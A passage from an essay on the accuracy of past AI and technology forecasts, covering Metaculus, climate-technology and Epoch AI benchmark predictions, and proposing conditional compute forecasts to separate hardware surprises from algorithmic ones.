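Forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress. A July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, described in a later analysis published by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In Steinhardt's contest, models improved more slowly than expected at recognizing images altered to deceive them. Turing expected too much from a given amount of storage, and Kurzweil expected computing power to become cheap sooner than it did.

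The tournament panel was too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by a factor of at least 30. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not reflect a general pessimism about technology.

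Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, close to the actual score of 40.7 percent. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the actual score was 72.6 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The compute trend had long been public by then, so the difference in accuracy between tests is hard to attribute to hardware.

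### Records that would settle the split

To divide a surprise with confidence, researchers need the same people to forecast compute and scores, and to give conditional forecasts of the score at several levels of compute. Suppose someone predicts a score of 60 percent overall, but 65 percent if the largest training run is as large as it later turns out to be. If the true score is 80 percent, 5 points of the surprise came from underestimating compute and 15 from underestimating its effect. Without the conditional forecasts, researchers have to guess the forecaster's s, as in the MATH calculation above.

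Some of the data needed to test this already exists. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* collects forecasts of the largest training run, and the site has also hosted questions on MATH and MMLU. Researchers could compare the compute and benchmark forecasts of people who made both. They could do the same with Hypermind's contest and with the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each of the tournament's questions on compute and methods. If low expectations of compute caused the surprise, people who expected larger training runs should also have predicted higher scores. If the two forecasts were unrelated, better knowledge of hardware would probably not have helped.

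Companies now rarely publish how much compute they use, which makes new compute forecasts hard to score. Developers could give the figure to an independent body after each release, so that researchers could score the forecasts without the figure becoming public. Forecasters should also record which new methods they expect, so that researchers can tell whether they misjudged scale or failed to foresee an invention.
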